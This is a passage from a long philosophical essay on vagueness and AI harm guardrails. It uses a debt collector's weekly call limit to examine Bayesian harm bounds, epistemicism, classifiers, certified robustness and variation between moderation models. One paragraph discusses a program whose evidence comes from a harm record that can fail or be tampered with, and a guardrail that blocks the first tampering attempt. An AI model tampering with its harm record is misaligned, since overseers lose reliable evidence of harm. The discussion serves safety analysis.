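No amount of observation can change these weights. All five theories assign the same probability to whatever is observed, so the program multiplies all five weights by the same number, and rescaling returns each to 20%. On Williamson's view, the way people talk fixes the cutoff, but evidence about how people talk doesn't help either, because the five theories can make the same predictions about what people say while differing on which cutoff it produces.

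The second bound applies here, but the first doesn't, because it requires theories that make different predictions about observations. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.01, and each theory has a weight of 20%, so the program keeps all five. Under one of them, 13 calls are harmful, so the bound on the chance of harm from 13 calls is 100%. The bound for 12 calls is 0%, so the guardrail stops at 12 for any *C* below 100%.

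The strictest cutoff that is still plausible sets the limit, regardless of the stakes. The engineer in the earlier example gives 1% to each cutoff from 8 to 12 and 19% to each from 13 to 17. If the true cutoff is 15, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.0095. The program then keeps even the theories with a weight of 1%, and the limit drops to 7. When she weighed harm against benefit, the same credences led her to 7 only if she rated the harm at more than 100.

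Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce excessive caution. This could help when a theory wrongly treats 5 calls as harmful. But a mentor can't knowingly demonstrate that 13 calls are harmless if nobody can know that they are.

Merging the five theories into one doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The merged theory gives 13 calls a 20% chance of being harmful, 14 calls a 40% chance and 15 calls a 60% chance, so a guardrail with *C* at 25% would allow 13. But these percentages describe her uncertainty rather than facts about harm. If there is a hidden cutoff at 15, the merged theory is not the true one, because 15 calls are certain to be harmful and 60% is not an upper bound.

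The paper discusses a similar pair of theories that data can't separate. In one, *H* is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, *H* is 1 when somebody has *recorded* harm. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. If the recording fails, the data come from the faulty record, so the theory about recorded harm tends to gain weight and the true theory, about actual harm, tends to lose it. With a small enough α, the program will probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

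The same thing can happen if the engineer asks people to label weeks as harmful or harmless. Suppose a panel labels weeks of 12 or more calls harmful. If every theory she considers assumes that the labels are correct, the program will soon settle on a cutoff of 12. But a theory that puts the cutoff at 15 and treats the panel as overcautious predicts the same labels, and it would have kept its share of the weight if she had included it. She can learn from the labels where the panel draws the line, but she has to assume that the panel is right to conclude that harm begins there.

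### When the truth is not among the theories

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among those the program considers (realizability). *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026) argues that this makes the guarantee nearly circular, because checking the assumption requires checking that the program's model of the world is good enough in everything that matters for harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The essay carries little authority, since it is an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on text written with language models. But Bengio and colleagues state the assumption themselves and show what can happen without it.

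In one example, a program considers only two theories about a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time, and starts by giving each half the weight. The coin is in fact fair, so both theories are wrong. Chance runs of heads and tails shift nearly all the weight to one theory, then to the other, and the switching continues forever.

The draft goes too far in claiming that the method has no approximate fallback. For independent samples, the paper notes that the weight can instead concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But this does little to protect a debtor, because a theory could predict every phone record almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the calls do to people, or about whether those effects amount to harm.

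The condition is unusually easy to meet for the cutoff alone, because the engineer can include every cutoff from 1 to 40, and if there is a single cutoff, it will be one of those. But if she gives all forty the same weight and wants 95% confidence, the program keeps them all, including a cutoff of 1, and the guardrail blocks every call. To get a usable limit, she has to give the lowest cutoffs little or no weight, based on her existing belief that a call or two does no harm, which she can't derive from the theorem.

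If Watson is right that harmful and harmless numbers are scattered through the borderline area, none of the forty theories is true, and the engineer would need a theory for every possible pattern. If she is unsure about each number from 8 to 17, there are 1,024 patterns, the same as the number of hidden lists in the bandit example. Each of these numbers is harmful in some patterns, so with equal weights and a small enough α, the limit is 7.

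People who reject hidden cutoffs have a more basic objection to the condition, because they don't think any of these theories is the true one. A supervaluationist could still accept the guardrail's limit of 12, but only because 12 calls are harmless on every acceptable cutoff, and the probability theorem doesn't strengthen that reason.

### Is it ordinary uncertainty?

All these calculations treat the engineer's doubt about 14 calls like doubt about a coin toss. Field (2000) argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that this is a mistake. Suppose we know all about Joe's income, assets and debts, and he is a borderline case of a rich person. Field thinks it would be misguided even to speculate about whether Joe is rich, and that somebody who understands this won't have degrees of confidence in "Joe is rich" and "Joe is not rich" that add up to 100%.

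In Field's model, your credence in a statement is the probability that it is *determinately* true. Suppose a phone record is smudged, and an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that it shows 10 calls, a 30% chance that it shows 14 and a 20% chance that it shows 20. She regards 10 as determinately harmless, 14 as borderline and 20 as determinately harmful. Her credence that the calls were harmful is 20%, and her credence that they weren't is 50%. The remaining 30% is her confidence that the case is borderline. She is still 100% confident that the calls were either harmful or not, because Field keeps classical logic and gives up only the usual rules of probability.

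If she learns that there were 14 calls, her credence that they are harmful and her credence that they aren't both drop to zero. Her expected loss is then ambiguous, because she could set the chance of harm at 0%, her credence that the calls are harmful, or at 100% minus her credence that they aren't, which is 100%. Suppose every number from 13 to 16 is borderline and harm counts as a loss of 6. The first choice gives her a limit of 16 and the second a limit of 12. Field's theory describes her state of mind but doesn't determine which limit she should choose.

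MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, discusses a related proposal by Stephen Schiffer, who thinks that borderline cases make us ambivalent rather than uncertain. If you are 50% confident that each of two fair coins will land heads, you should be 25% confident that both will. Suppose instead that one coin is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, and you half-believe each claim. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old. An epistemicist has to say that you should be 25% confident, at least if the two claims are independent, and that your confidence in the combined claim should shrink towards zero as you add more borderline claims.

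This is a good reason to doubt that ambivalence is uncertainty, but Schiffer's replacement rules have worse results. For cases that are certainly borderline, they match the degree theorist's rules: the lower of the two degrees for "and", and 1 minus the degree for "not". MacFarlane adapts an objection by Keefe, restated here for phone calls. Suppose you believe to degree 0.4 that 13 calls are harmful and to degree 0.5 that 14 are. The rules then assign 0.4 both to the absurd claim that 13 calls are harmful and 14 are not, and to the sensible claim that both are harmful. Equal credence in the cutoffs from 13 to 17 gives the absurd claim 0% and the sensible one 20%. MacFarlane also shows that when uncertainty and ambivalence mix, degrees that should add up to 1 can add up to 0.97. He still finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling, but thinks Schiffer hasn't yet worked out the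 rules.

The way people answer questions also counts against treating the doubt as ordinary ignorance. Dorr imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If you ask her whether it is at least 65% full, "I don't know" is the right answer. If you ask whether it is pretty full, the same answer would mislead you, because you would think she can't see the glass well. Similarly, an engineer who says she doesn't know whether 14 calls are harmful may sound as though she hasn't studied their effects.

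Epistemicists can reply that what is helpful to say differs from what is reasonable to believe. They can also point out that it is odd to have no confidence in either of two statements when you are certain that exactly one is true. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if 14 calls are harmful and another pays $1 if they aren't. On Field's account, you have zero credence that the first ticket will pay and the same for the second, yet you are certain that one of them will. Field accepts this, and thinks it seems odd only because people assume that classical logic requires classical probabilities. Williamson, who keeps classical logic partly because it fits well with other theories, can also keep the usual rules of probability without taking on further commitments.

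Field's deeper complaint is that epistemicists treat the question of whether Joe is rich like one about the inside of a black hole, which may have an answer that nobody can ever learn. As with the earlier example from quantum mechanics, an epistemicist can accept that some unanswerable questions have no answer and still deny that questions about vague words are among them. So the objection won't persuade anyone who already accepts a hidden cutoff, but it shows that not everyone in the dispute can use probabilities over cutoffs in the same sense.

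The engineer can avoid much of the dispute by assigning a loss to the distress the calls cause, instead of to their being "harmful". A fixed loss *L* that arrives all at once at the cutoff was never very plausible, since the 15th call may cause barely more distress than the 14th. Suppose the loss from *n* calls is *n*²/24. The 12th call then adds slightly less than 1 to the loss and the 13th slightly more, so if each call is still worth 1, she should stop at 12, whether or not "harmful" has a cutoff. She would still have to justify the loss she assigns to distress, and she would have to decide which calls are "harmful" if a contract, a law or her own specification forbade them.

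## Whether a learned classifier finds the line or draws one

An engineer whose contract forbids "harmful" calls could use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, to determine what counts as harmful. Suppose 100 people label every number of weekly calls from 0 to 40 as harmful or harmless. The trained classifier then gives each number a score close to the share of people who labelled it harmful.

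| Calls a week | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The engineer also picks a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a week harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the smallest number it labels harmful is 12. With 0.7 it is 14, and with 0.8 it is 15, the true cutoff in our example. Anyone with the model can compute the classifier's boundary exactly, however vague the word "harmful" is.

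We can read the boundary at 12 as a stipulation. The engineer has defined a new exact predicate, "flagged", that applies to any week this model scores above 0.5. A week with twelve calls is flagged by definition, and someone who thinks the calls are harmless can agree that it is flagged.

The classifier might instead be estimating the true cutoff, in which case its estimate can be wrong. In our example it is 3 calls too low. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) describes this approach for "tall", using a probability to express uncertainty about whether someone's height is above an unknown threshold. People who reject hidden cutoffs can't accept this interpretation, but they can agree that the classifier estimates how people would label a week, which anyone can check by asking more people.

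Or the classifier might find the cutoff, so that people who use it would know where harm begins. A correct output isn't enough to give them that knowledge, because the engineer could have picked the right threshold, 0.8, by luck.

### Kerr and Scharp's case for discovery

In *The End of Vagueness*, Kerr and Scharp (2022) make the strongest case that machines could discover the cutoffs. Companies such as Google and Facebook collect so much data about what people say and do that it is becoming possible to survey how a whole community uses a word. This looked impossible in 1994, when Williamson published his book.

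Kerr and Scharp read Williamson's claim that nobody can know the cutoffs as a claim about human physical limits, like the claim that we can't travel to another solar system. They quote him as saying that an epistemicist has no special reason to assert or deny that a being with far greater cognitive powers could know whether a borderline thin person is thin. If machines give people greater powers, a case that was borderline in 1994 may not be borderline now.

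They find four grounds in Williamson's book for thinking that the cutoffs are unknowable, and reply to each.

| Williamson's ground | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can survey everything people do with a word. | Companies now collect enough data on use to support generalisations about the rest. |
| People could easily have used the word a little differently, which would have moved the cutoff. | Only certain central patterns of use fix a meaning, and small differences don't disturb them. |
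| Nobody knows how use determines meaning. | Linguists' theories of meaning, and the evidence for them, already show how. |
| Use includes mistakes, which nobody can separate from the rest. | Mistakes about particular cases don't affect the central patterns. |

The last three replies rely on a claim from linguistics that meaning depends mostly on which sentences speakers take to entail, contradict or mean the same as others. For example, anyone who accepts "He buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" will also accept "He buttered the bread in the kitchen", and a good theory has to preserve that entailment. People who mistake some windows for doors still make the right inferences about windows.

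Kerr and Scharp then imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". A user points her phone at a wall and asks whether it is mauve. The app takes account of the lighting and the conversation, and answers that the wall is lavender. It might use language-processing algorithms, classifiers or an "artificial theorist", which would construct a theory of meaning from data, much as algorithms have inferred equations of motion from data about moving objects. A debt adviser could ask the app whether 14 calls a week are harmful, and in our example it should answer no. Kerr and Scharp admit that no such app exists, but they expect one in the near future and think it is up to epistemicists to show that it is technologically impossible.

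They call their weaker doctrine technological epistemicism. It keeps the sharp boundaries and the idea that vagueness is ignorance, but on this view people can overcome the ignorance as they gather more data about how words are used and learn to process it. They don't claim to know that this is true of every vague word, and find it more plausible that there are several kinds of vagueness and that data can remove only the kind that consists of ignorance. If "harmful" is vague because people have never settled what it means, the app has no answer to find.

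### From use to a number

Williamson had already denied that data about use would be enough. In passages that Kerr and Scharp quote, he says there is "no algorithm" for calculating meaning from use, and denies that the true line is where a majority, or everybody, starts to assent. In our example, a majority labels a week harmful if it has at least 12 calls, but the cutoff is 15. Majorities can make systematic mistakes, and the labellers might, for instance, have imagined ruder calls than the polite script allows.

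Kerr and Scharp correctly point out that he gives no argument for the claim that there is no algorithm. But linguists are unlikely to have one for "harmful" already. Speakers' judgments about entailment show that if 14 calls are harmful then 15 are, and that no week is both harmful and harmless, but every cutoff from 1 to 40 fits those judgments. Linguists would have to use people's verdicts on particular weeks to find the number, and then the small differences and mistakes that the replies set aside would matter again.

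Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection, that knowing linguists' theories isn't the same as knowing where a word's boundary lies. They answer that these theories assign each word an exact set of things it applies to, and that epistemicists now bear the burden of proof. But a theory can assign "harmful" an exact set of weeks without anyone knowing which set. Even the linguist Christopher Kennedy, who accepts exact cutoffs, wrote in 2011 that changes in speakers' dispositions can shift them in ways "too complicated to calculate". Kerr and Scharp reply that this may have been true only in 2011.

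Testing the app would be difficult too. They compare it to a classifier that recognises photos of cats with 95% accuracy when the average person manages 90%. Researchers can measure this because they know which test photos contain cats, but nobody knows the correct label for 14 calls a week. A classifier's measured accuracy on borderline weeks is therefore only how often it agrees with the people who labelled them. Wright thinks we don't even have a clear idea of what it would be to locate a cutoff.

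Suppose the engineer trains a classifier only on weeks that everyone agrees about, with 0 to 7 calls labelled harmless and 22 or more labelled harmful. Fifteen cutoffs, from 8 to 22, fit this data. One common kind of classifier draws its line halfway between the nearest examples on each side, here at 14.5. It therefore labels a week with 14 calls harmless and a week with 15 harmful, which is right, but only by luck. If people had agreed about harm only from 24 calls upwards, the classifier would have drawn the line at 15.5 and wrongly labelled a week with 15 calls harmless.

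Someone who thinks the classifier finds the cutoff could reply that its line, unlike a lucky guess, depends on how people use the word "harmful". If they had used it differently, the training data would have been different and the line might have moved too. This makes the classifier a little like the engineer we imagined earlier, whose instinct followed every small change in use. But the classifier is reliable in this way only if its line moves whenever the cutoff does, and by the same amount, which nobody can check without another way to find the cutoff.

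Kerr and Scharp also give an example from botany, where classifiers trained on labelled plants can outperform many experts. They imagine a plant that experts can't classify, although they know its genetics and biochemistry. A classifier trained on experts' labels correctly classifies it as an orchid, and "orchid" becomes less vague. But Kerr and Scharp assume from the start that the plant is an orchid. They accept that if a botanist had mislabelled an orchid, the classifier would have repeated the mistake, so its output can't by itself show that the plant is an orchid.

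An epistemicist could add that if the classifier did settle the question, the plant was never an absolute borderline case. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, would doubt the app for a different reason. In 1902 he defined vagueness as uncertainty that arises because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". If he was right, a complete record of how people use "harmful" would only show that they hadn't settled whether the word applies to 14 calls.

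Williamson has the stronger argument about existing classifiers, because nobody has shown that their training correctly derives meaning from use. But he hasn't ruled out a better method, so Kerr and Scharp are right that unknowability "in principle" needs more support than he gives it.

### What newer language models add

Kerr and Scharp wrote when GPT-3 was a leading example of what language models could do. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks such models are now genuine users of language. But Williamson holds that people understand a word by being fully trained in using it, which doesn't require knowing its boundary. A model that uses "harmful" as well as any person may be just as unable to locate the cutoff. Lupyan likewise notes that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgments about grammar.

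Lawyers face a related question, because American judges often give weight to the "ordinary meaning" of a legal term. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) gives the argument for consulting language models, which is that they learn from ordinary language, so their interpretations should be close to ordinary use. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that their interpretations depend heavily on the wording of the question. But even if a model described ordinary use perfectly, we would still have to work out the cutoff from that use.

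Recent experiments mostly compare models with people, which can't show whether either has found a true cutoff. *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* (2024) describes a test meant to measure the threshold at which people and models change their answer about whether "many" things in a group are yellow, given the group's size and the number of yellow things in it. In *VAQUUM* (2025), models that process both images and text partly followed people's judgments about vague quantity words, but how closely they agreed depended on the testing method. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku blurred distinctions between vague words for intensity when it turned them into numbers, and that context mattered more than the choice of word. The experiment had no human comparison, so the blurring may come from English rather than from the model.

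A sharp change inside a model may also have nothing to do with a word's meaning. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined how six small models represent numbers. When one number had more digits than the other, as with 9 and 10 or 99 and 100, their representations were further apart than the numbers' sizes would predict. There was no comparable jump between temperatures that people call cold and hot. A harm classifier built on such a model might therefore separate 9 calls from 10 because of the extra digit. Cacioli didn't test judgments of harm, so this is only a possibility, but it is worth checking before concluding that a classifier with a sharp boundary has found the line.

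Agreement between models wouldn't settle whether they find the line or draw one. An undated page from the AI company Opper shows 13 models all denying that there is a precise point at which sand becomes a pile, but they may just have learned the most common answer to a famous puzzle. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites an experiment in which different models applied the same written principles. When the question was what benefits humanity, they disagreed on 85% of the scenarios. The paper argues that agreement might have been worse, because it would have made one reasonable interpretation look like the only correct one.

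A more capable model might come closer to the artificial theorist. It could look for a rule that derives a word's meaning from its use, test the rule on words whose boundaries we know, such as "teenager", and then apply it to "harmful". This approach is more promising than training on labels alone. But "teenager" has an exact boundary because speakers accept a definition, and a rule that works for such words may fail for words without an accepted definition.

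### Would more information reveal the boundary?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that epistemicism and preference learning both treat vagueness as uncertainty. In preference learning, a program observes people's behaviour and infers how much they value different outcomes. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what these are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

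They say epistemicism implies that more information may help reveal where a boundary "actually is or could be drawn". Williamson's version doesn't imply this, since he thinks our ignorance of the boundary is unavoidable. Technological epistemicism fits their description much better. Information can also help someone decide where a boundary could be drawn even if no hidden boundary exists.

Preference learning doesn't depend on epistemicism either. A program could learn from a debtor's behaviour that she prefers 10 calls to 14, and someone who rejects hidden cutoffs could use that result. Dobbe and colleagues also link epistemicism to the idea that any option must be better than, worse than or as good as any other. But bivalence requires only that each of these three claims be true or false, so all three could be false.

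Their main conclusion is more convincing. They argue that mathematical formalism alone can't resolve vagueness about safety, and that developers have to deliberate with the people a system affects, who must be able to object. A proof about flagged weeks, for example, doesn't show whether those weeks are harmful. Deliberation wouldn't reveal a hidden cutoff either, but it could give the engineer reasons to draw her line in a particular place.

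### Choosing a stipulated line

Even if a classifier's line is only a stipulation, some lines are better than others. A classifier that flags a week with one call or passes a week with 40 is a poor substitute for "harmful" on any theory of vagueness. A classifier should also never flag one week and pass another that differs only in having more calls. The engineer can check both requirements by computing the label for every number of calls from 0 to 40.

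The inputs matter too. Dobbe and colleagues warn that a model can leave out things people would want to discuss. A classifier given only the weekly total can't distinguish seven calls spread over a week from seven in one afternoon.

Many lines would pass these tests, and the choice between them depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 0.5 limits the program to 11 calls, and 0.8 limits it to 14. A lender that would rather lose some useful calls than distress a debtor has a reason to choose 0.5. But 0.5 is not correct in itself, and a debtor could reasonably ask who labelled the weeks and why a bare majority should be the standard.

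Kerr and Scharp expect people to trust a machine's boundaries only if the machine can explain them, so their imaginary app has an "Explain Answer" button. The button could use SHAP, an existing method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP might show a debtor that the number of calls mattered more than their timing. She would then know how the classifier reached its label, but this wouldn't justify the threshold.

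A yes-or-no label also hides whether a case was borderline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, which a "yes" or "no" doesn't show. The debt collector's engineer could add a third label, "borderline", for scores between 0.4 and 0.8, and have a person review those weeks. She would then have two stipulated lines instead of one, but nobody would mistake a score of 0.56 for a clear case of harm.

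It also matters whether people can see and challenge the line. The CFPB took public comments on its seven-call limit, but retraining a classifier could move its boundary from 12 to 13 without anyone deciding to move it.

### When the classifier changes the word

Suppose most lenders adopt the classifier with a boundary at 12, courts begin to cite its labels, and debtors learn to complain about the 12th call. If use fixes meaning, as Williamson thinks, the cutoff for "harmful" could move from 15 towards 12. The classifier's boundary would then become more accurate because people had followed it.

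There is some reason to take this seriously. Koslow (2022), in *Meaning change and changing meaning*, holds that changes in a word's use can change its meaning, within empirical constraints. Researchers also sometimes reuse a model's labels as the correct answers in later datasets, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes this as a way for one interpretation to become the default. But a new definition doesn't always catch on. According to Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, philosophers who try to improve concepts have been slow to develop ways of testing what helps or hinders the spread of a revised concept. "Harmful" hasn't come to mean "flagged by the classifier" as long as people can sensibly say, "The system flagged that week, but it wasn't harmful."

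If the cutoff did move to 12, a program that places 14 calls a week would go from harmless to harmful without changing its behaviour. The debtor would be no worse off, because the calls would affect her exactly as before. But the lender might now be breaking a contract that forbids "harmful" calls, depending on whether the contract uses the old meaning or the new one.

In *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, Jackman (2004) suggests that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. In 1650, English speakers didn't distinguish gold from platinum. Chemists could tell them apart by the time people found large amounts of platinum, so we now say that someone who called a platinum ring "gold" in 1650 was wrong. If people had found the platinum sooner, they might have counted it as a kind of gold, and we would say that the same speaker was right. Jackman thinks an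 epistemicist could explain our ignorance of the cutoffs by saying that nobody can know them yet because future speakers haven't settled them.

On this view, if people eventually adopt a classifier's line at 12 calls, their doing so could make it true that 12 calls were harmful all along. It could equally become true that 16 calls had never been harmful, if people adopt a classifier that lenders set at 20, though this would do little for a debtor who had received 16. Jackman can reply that later use settles only what people's earlier statements meant, not how the calls affected anyone.

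He also admits that people may never make words like "bald" exact. He replies that speakers are still committed to doing so someday. But a commitment to draw a line somewhere doesn't determine whether it should be at 12 or at 15.

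## Margins around a classifier's own boundary

An engineer can easily compute how close 14 calls a week are to a classifier's boundary, even though nobody can measure how close they are to being harmful. The classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags any week with 12 or more calls. It passes a week with 9 calls, and would still pass it if the count changed by up to 2 in either direction. Computer scientists call a verdict robust if it stays the same under small changes in the input. The verdict has certified robustness if someone has proved that it stays the same for every input within some distance *r* of the original, called the certified radius.

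*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as robust at an input *x* if it gives the same verdict on every input *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*. This looks much like the ordinary margin-for-error principle, on which someone knows P only if P is true in all sufficiently similar cases.

| Ordinary margin for error | Certified robustness |
|---|---|
| the actual case, *a* | the input, *x* |
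| how much another case differs from *a* | how much another input differs from *x* |
| a margin, *d*, that depends on how well someone can judge | a radius, *r*, that an engineer chooses or computes |
| P is *true* in every case within *d* | the verdict is *the same* for every input within *r* |
| a necessary condition for knowing P | a fact about the classifier that someone can prove |

A classifier can give the same false verdict throughout a neighbourhood. The classifier in our example flags every week with 12 to 16 calls, so its verdict on a week with 14 calls is robust with a radius of 2, even though 14 calls are harmless. A laxer classifier that flagged only weeks with 20 or more calls would pass a week with 17 calls, and that verdict would be robust with the same radius, even though 17 calls are harmful.

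The engineer also doesn't need robustness to know the verdict. She can run the classifier on 12 calls and see that it flags them, although it would have passed 11. Robustness helps when she is unsure of the input. If her records show 14 calls but may be off by 2, she can know from a certificate with a radius of 2 that the classifier would flag the true number too.

### Computing a radius

Because calls come in whole numbers, she can check every neighbour. Images and texts have far too many neighbours for that, so Leino and colleagues use a bound on how fast a classifier's scores can change. In the debt collector's case, suppose one more or one fewer call never changes the score by more than 0.13, which is the step between 11 and 12 calls. The score for 14 calls is 0.75, or 0.25 above the threshold. A change of one call can't lower the score that far, but the bound allows a change of two calls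 to lower it by 0.26, which would cross the threshold. The method therefore certifies a radius of 1. The real radius is 2, so the certified radius is too small, but a valid bound never makes it too large.

Another method, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) helped to establish, runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common verdict. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the radius as ½σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the most common verdict and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 2, *p* is 90% and *q* is 10%, the radius is about 2.6. The certificate applies to the noisy procedure as a whole, not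 to the classifier inside it.

For texts, someone also has to define a small change. *CluCERT* (2025) counts changed tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But "We will not phone your employer" is one word away from "We will now phone your employer", and only the second is a threat. A classifier that is robust to any one-word change in the first sentence gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them, so a larger radius isn't always better for text.

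### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

Suppose a classifier's inputs form a connected set (one without gaps), such as every level of distress from 0 to 100. If the classifier passes some inputs and flags others, it can't be robust at every input, however small the radius *r*.

1. Since there are no gaps, we can get from A to B through a finite series of inputs, each within *r* of the one before.
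2. If the classifier were robust at every input, each input in the series would get the same verdict as the one before.
3. The classifier passes A, so it would pass every input in the series, including B.
4. But it flags B, so it isn't robust at every input.

This is the sorites argument again, with "the classifier passes" in place of "harmless". It isn't puzzling, because anyone can run the classifier and find the false premise. For weekly calls, that premise is "If the classifier passes 11 calls, it passes 12." The proof still works for whole numbers, despite the gaps between them, if the radius is at least 1.

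Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove a similar result and illustrate it with a single-input classifier. They trained it on five examples, labelled 0 at the values 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and labelled 1 at the values 0.7 and 1. It switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. Someone who tested it only on those examples would find it robust for any radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switch, even though it isn't robust for any radius at the switch itself.

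Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" is too strong. They are right that robust verdicts on a sample of inputs don't show that the other verdicts are robust. But a certificate for a week with 9 calls remains correct even if the verdict at 12 calls isn't robust, and Leino and colleagues never expected robustness at every point.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) weakens the robustness requirement by considering only inputs on which the classifier's confidence, the gap between its scores for the two verdicts, is at least δ. If the score for "harmless" is 1 minus the score for "harmful", the gap is 0.14 at 11 calls, 0.12 at 12 and at least 0.34 everywhere else. With δ at 0.2, every remaining verdict stays the same if the number of calls changes by one. But this excludes the weeks with 11 and 12 calls, which a debtor and a lender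 are most likely to argue about.

### A third verdict

Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier abstain when it can't certify its verdict. With a radius of 1, the debt collector's classifier abstains on 11 and 12 calls, because one call more or fewer could change the verdict. It passes 10 calls or fewer and flags 13 or more. Two weeks that differ by at most 2 calls therefore never get opposite verdicts. This meets Leino and colleagues' definition of *global* robustness, under which an abstention isn't the opposite of either verdict.

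But the abstention zone has exact edges. The classifier passes 10 calls and abstains on 11, so one call still changes what it does. If abstaining counts as a verdict, the proof above applies again, and the classifier can't be robust at every point. Adding a second zone around each edge would only create more edges. This regress resembles higher-order vagueness, except that anyone can compute where each zone begins.

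The engineer also has to decide what the program does when the classifier abstains after the tenth call. The effective limit is 10 calls if it stops and 12 if it dials. She could ask a person to decide, but then the outcome depends on that person's judgment of a borderline case. If too few calls can also do harm, she can't assume that stopping is safe.

Leino and colleagues hope that a well-trained classifier will abstain only on inputs unlike any real data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, one of their models classified 63% of images correctly with certification at a large radius. Few people write a digit halfway between a 3 and a 7, but lenders may well make a borderline number of calls, such as 11 a week, so a harm classifier would probably have to abstain on real cases.

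*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest training example, but abstains if that example is more than a distance τ away. Suppose the training examples are again the undisputed weeks, those with 0 to 7 calls or with 22 or more. If τ is 3, the rule passes weeks with up to 10 calls, abstains from 11 to 18 and flags 19 or more. The abstention zone contains the true cutoff, 15, and is centred on the cases people disagree about rather than on a line that training happened to produce. But the engineer still has to choose τ. If τ were 7, the rule would never abstain, and it would label a week with 15 calls harmful.

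### Training the classifier again

Robustness tests keep the classifier fixed and vary the input. Epistemicists instead explain our ignorance of the cutoff by keeping the cases fixed and noting that people could have used "harmful" slightly differently. The nearest counterpart for a classifier is to retrain it with a small change to the process.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) did this with classifiers for toxic text. They trained one model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose performance was close enough to a published classifier's. They did the same with a second model and dataset, keeping 16 of 20 versions, then tested both groups on texts from four datasets.

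| | First model (35 versions) | Second model (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The first row looks more alarming than the second, partly because a text counts even if only one version out of 35 dissents. On the contested texts, a typical split for the first model was about 5 versions against 30. The datasets were also difficult. The published classifier used as the standard classified 83% of the texts correctly in one dataset but only 58% in another, where guessing might do nearly as well. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from weak classifiers. But even on the dataset with 83% accuracy, at least two versions disagreed about 28.6% of the texts.

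Gomez and colleagues found that the versions disagreed more about texts that had divided human annotators, although nobody had told the models which texts those were. But the versions also disagreed about some texts on which the annotators were unanimous. Since people should disagree about borderline cases, a conflict between versions doesn't show that a case is borderline.

The comparison with language use is also loose because a random seed has nothing to do with what "toxic" means, whereas Williamson thinks that people's use of a word fixes its meaning. Training on labels from a different group of people would be a closer comparison. Still, an engineer can retrain a classifier and count the results, which is an advantage over the philosophers' thought experiment.

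Suppose she trains the debt collector's classifier five times, and the five versions start flagging at 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 calls. All five pass 10 calls and flag 14, so she might decide to trust only unanimous results. She would then confidently flag 14 calls, even though 14 calls are harmless. The five versions learned from the same panel, so retraining can't reveal a mistake the whole panel made.

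Systems from different companies vary much more. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven hate speech detectors on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. From the scores and verdicts, they inferred that Mistral's moderation service flags sentences that score above 0.629 and that OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. The scores aren't on a common scale, so the lower threshold doesn't make OpenAI's service stricter. For the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Google's system to 0.943 for Mistral's.

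Some of these differences have little to do with borderline cases. Positive sentences about white nationalists scored above 0.99 on Mistral's service and about 0.02 on OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes think Mistral's service relies mainly on which group a sentence is about, and OpenAI's on what the sentence says about the group. Both verdicts could be very robust, since neither score is near its threshold.

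Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

### What strict thresholds cost

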